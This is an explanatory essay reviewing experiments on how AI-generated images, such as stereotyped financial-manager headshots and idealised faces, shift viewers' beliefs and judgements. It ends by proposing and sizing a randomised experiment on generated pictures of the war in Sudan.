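Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested participants before and after they saw generated pictures. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results were White men, while men of any race make up 44.3 percent of financial managers in the United States.

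In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Then they saw generated images of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, roughly as long as people look at a picture while scrolling on a phone. Finally, they repeated the first task.

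The share of White men among participants' choices rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent after they viewed the generated images. In a control group that viewed fractals (abstract computer patterns), the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, but with only 100 participants it could plausibly be from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

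The short viewing time makes this experiment more realistic than showing people six pictures with a questionnaire attached. But the fractals are a poor control because, unlike a long run of White male managers, they don't hint at what the researchers expect. Generated images of managers in realistic demographic proportions would have been a better control. They would also have shown whether accurate pictures make people's beliefs more accurate, which matters to anyone who hopes to steer a model.

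In other tasks, Glickman and Sharot did find that accurate software helped. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and then saw an algorithm's answer. An accurate algorithm made their later judgements more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased by about the same amount, but participants said the accurate one had influenced them more. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* applies a similar idea to first impressions, with a simulated assistant that suggests character traits for strangers' faces and either reinforces or challenges gender stereotypes. Unlike a picture of a street, both kinds of software give people an answer they can adopt.

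### When pictures push judgements the other way

Viewers' beliefs don't always shift towards what they have seen. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 image generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, American raters judged the faces more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale.

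The default also varied with nationality. Faces from "Nigerian" prompts scored lowest on all three automatic measures of attractiveness, below those from "Black" prompts, though the highest-scoring group differed between measures. On average, "Mexican" faces also scored below "Hispanic/Latino" ones, and "Indian" faces below "South Asian" ones, but "Korean" faces scored above those for the broader group. The measures may favour White faces, but the gap in scores between Black and White people was much smaller in photographs than in generated pictures.

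The researchers then asked 570 Americans to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some applicants had real faces, some had retouched versions of those faces, and some had generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Every participant also assessed the same twelve real candidates. People who had seen the generated faces were less inclined to interview those twelve than people who had seen only real faces (72.5 percent against 77.4 percent), and rated them about 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 lower for trustworthiness. The differences in interviews and hireability were only just statistically significant. Retouched faces had no such effect.

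Participants had no obvious reason to think the researchers wanted harsher ratings, so this finding is less likely to reflect what they thought was expected of them. But the generated faces differed from the real ones in polish and racial mix as well as attractiveness. The researchers also chose the generated faces for their looks, so ordinary output might have a smaller effect.

People's estimates of how common something is moved towards what the pictures showed, but when they rated how good a real person was, they compared that person with the pictures. If the same happens with places, a developer who responds to Ugandans' complaints with spotless, glossy pictures of Kampala might make a photograph of an ordinary street there look worse. Nobody seems to have tested this.

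### What a label changes

Labelling generated pictures is a popular remedy, but the SDXL studies found no sign that it changes how the pictures affect beliefs. Estimates did not differ significantly between people who thought AI had made the pictures and people who thought an artist had. But a study with 135 people in each group would often miss a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

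The choice of label matters too. For news and charity appeals, the question is whether people trust a picture less when they learn that it isn't a photograph. Comparing an AI label with an artist label can't answer this, because an artist's picture of a bearded man is as invented as a model's and no better as evidence about beards.

Other studies find that labels do affect how people judge a picture. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-made portraits higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but telling them a picture was AI-generated lowered their rating.

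*Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) tested whether people notice the bias. The study's AI-generated portraits of people in science and technology jobs almost all showed White men, usually older ones. In an experiment, 495 participants saw less bias in pictures they believed AI had made, but only when the pictures showed college students. When the pictures showed older people, participants were more outraged at the AI than at a human creator. Labeling pictures as AI-made may therefore make people less likely to notice stereotypes of one group and more outraged by stereotypes of another.

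The German digital research institute bidt reports preliminary findings that people consider AI systems fairer than human creators of texts and images but think AI content should be checked more closely. Checking helps only viewers who know what to look for, and even some of the Swiss raters did not notice the Bavarian lederhosen.

Knowing about stereotypes doesn't always stop people from using them. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments in which 2,994 American adults were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the pictures offered were stereotyped. Awareness led some people to avoid stereotypes they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless. It may therefore not help someone choosing among four pictures of Uganda, because a thatched hut probably looks harmless to someone who isn't Ugandan.

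Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that people's beliefs can depend on whether they think a source is an AI or a person. Participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that leaned towards "sad". They gradually leaned the same way, though less so when the researchers told them that the AI was another person. If this carries over to generated images, an AI label could even strengthen the effect among people who think software is more objective than people are.

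### Refugees in boats

Experiments with generated images have mostly tested estimates and first impressions. Estimating how many men have beards is very different from deciding how many refugees a country should admit. Researchers who study cultivation make a similar distinction between estimates, such as the share of people who become victims of crime, and attitudes, such as whether strangers deserve trust.

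News photographs offer better evidence on attitudes. In *When the lens is too wide*, Azevedo, De Beukelaer and colleagues (2021) note that most pictures of Syrian refugees in Western media showed large groups in which no one was identifiable, much like the Australian front pages that Bleiker studied. They found that such pictures lead viewers to dehumanise refugees, and that this has political consequences.

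A photograph of one recognisable victim may have had the opposite effect. According to The Conversation, public response to the Syrian crisis was tepid until 2015, when newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned toddler on a Turkish beach. Donations to refugee charities then surged, and the European Union changed its policy on refugees. The timing suggests that the picture mattered, but many people were also crossing the Mediterranean that year, so we can't tell how much of the response it caused.

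Many generated pictures of the war in Ukraine are just as distant, so they may also make viewers care less about the inhabitants. But the experiments used photographs of refugees, and a picture without people may affect viewers differently from one with a faceless crowd. Viewers might feel sorry for a ruined city or hardly think about who lived there.

### An experiment on a war

No published experiment seems to have tested whether generated pictures of a country, a war or an aid project change what viewers believe about it. The closest studies measured other things, such as students' ratings of pictures of Gaza or clicks on a charity's advertisements.

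A better test could use the war in Sudan, which many Europeans and Americans know little about. Participants would receive a short daily news digest for two weeks, in which one item in five concerned Sudan. Everyone would read the same words, but the researchers would assign people at random to one of four sets of pictures:

- an image model's default pictures for those news items
- pictures from the same model, steered to include recognisable individuals, perpetrators where the story mentions them, and ordinary life
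- photographs from news agencies
- pictures unrelated to Sudan, such as maps or landscapes from elsewhere

Comparing the default pictures with the unrelated ones would show whether they have any effect. Comparing them with the agency photographs would show whether the image model's effect is worse than that of existing press pictures. The steered pictures would show whether changing the default helps. Each group needs dozens of different pictures, because a result based on six could be due to one memorable face.

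The questions should come the day after the last digest and again two months later, mixed with questions about other countries to hide the purpose. Some should have a known answer, such as how many displaced Sudanese people live in camps, which the International Organization for Migration estimates. Others should ask whether Sudanese people can rebuild their own country, how much aid to send and how many refugees to admit. Participants could also keep a small bonus or give part of it to a relief charity, which is harder to fake because giving costs them money. The researchers would have to tell everyone afterwards which pictures were invented, to avoid spreading false pictures of the war.

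The effect would probably be small, because the pictures would be a minor part of what people saw in those two weeks. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a sensible target. If guesses about camps have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 2.5 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

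people. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.34 | 136 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

With 135 people per group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.1 only about one time in eight. When it did, the published estimate would be at least 0.24, more than twice the true effect. The larger effects in small studies, including the 0.46 for financial managers, may therefore be overestimates.

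Testing three comparisons calls for a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number of people needed in each group from 1,570 to about 2,090. If a quarter of the participants drop out before the second survey, each group has to start with about 2,790 people, or 11,200 in all. If participants also answer the main questions before the first digest, and their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.6, the total falls by 36 percent, to about 7,100. That is a large experiment, but survey companies recruit samples of that size.

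With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations, so an estimate near zero would rule out most effects worth worrying about from two weeks of pictures. It would not rule out an effect from ten years of exposure, which is what Gerbner had in mind. To test for that, researchers would need to repeat the same questions for years among people whose exposure differs for reasons other than taste, for example because one newspaper began using generated pictures and a similar one did not.
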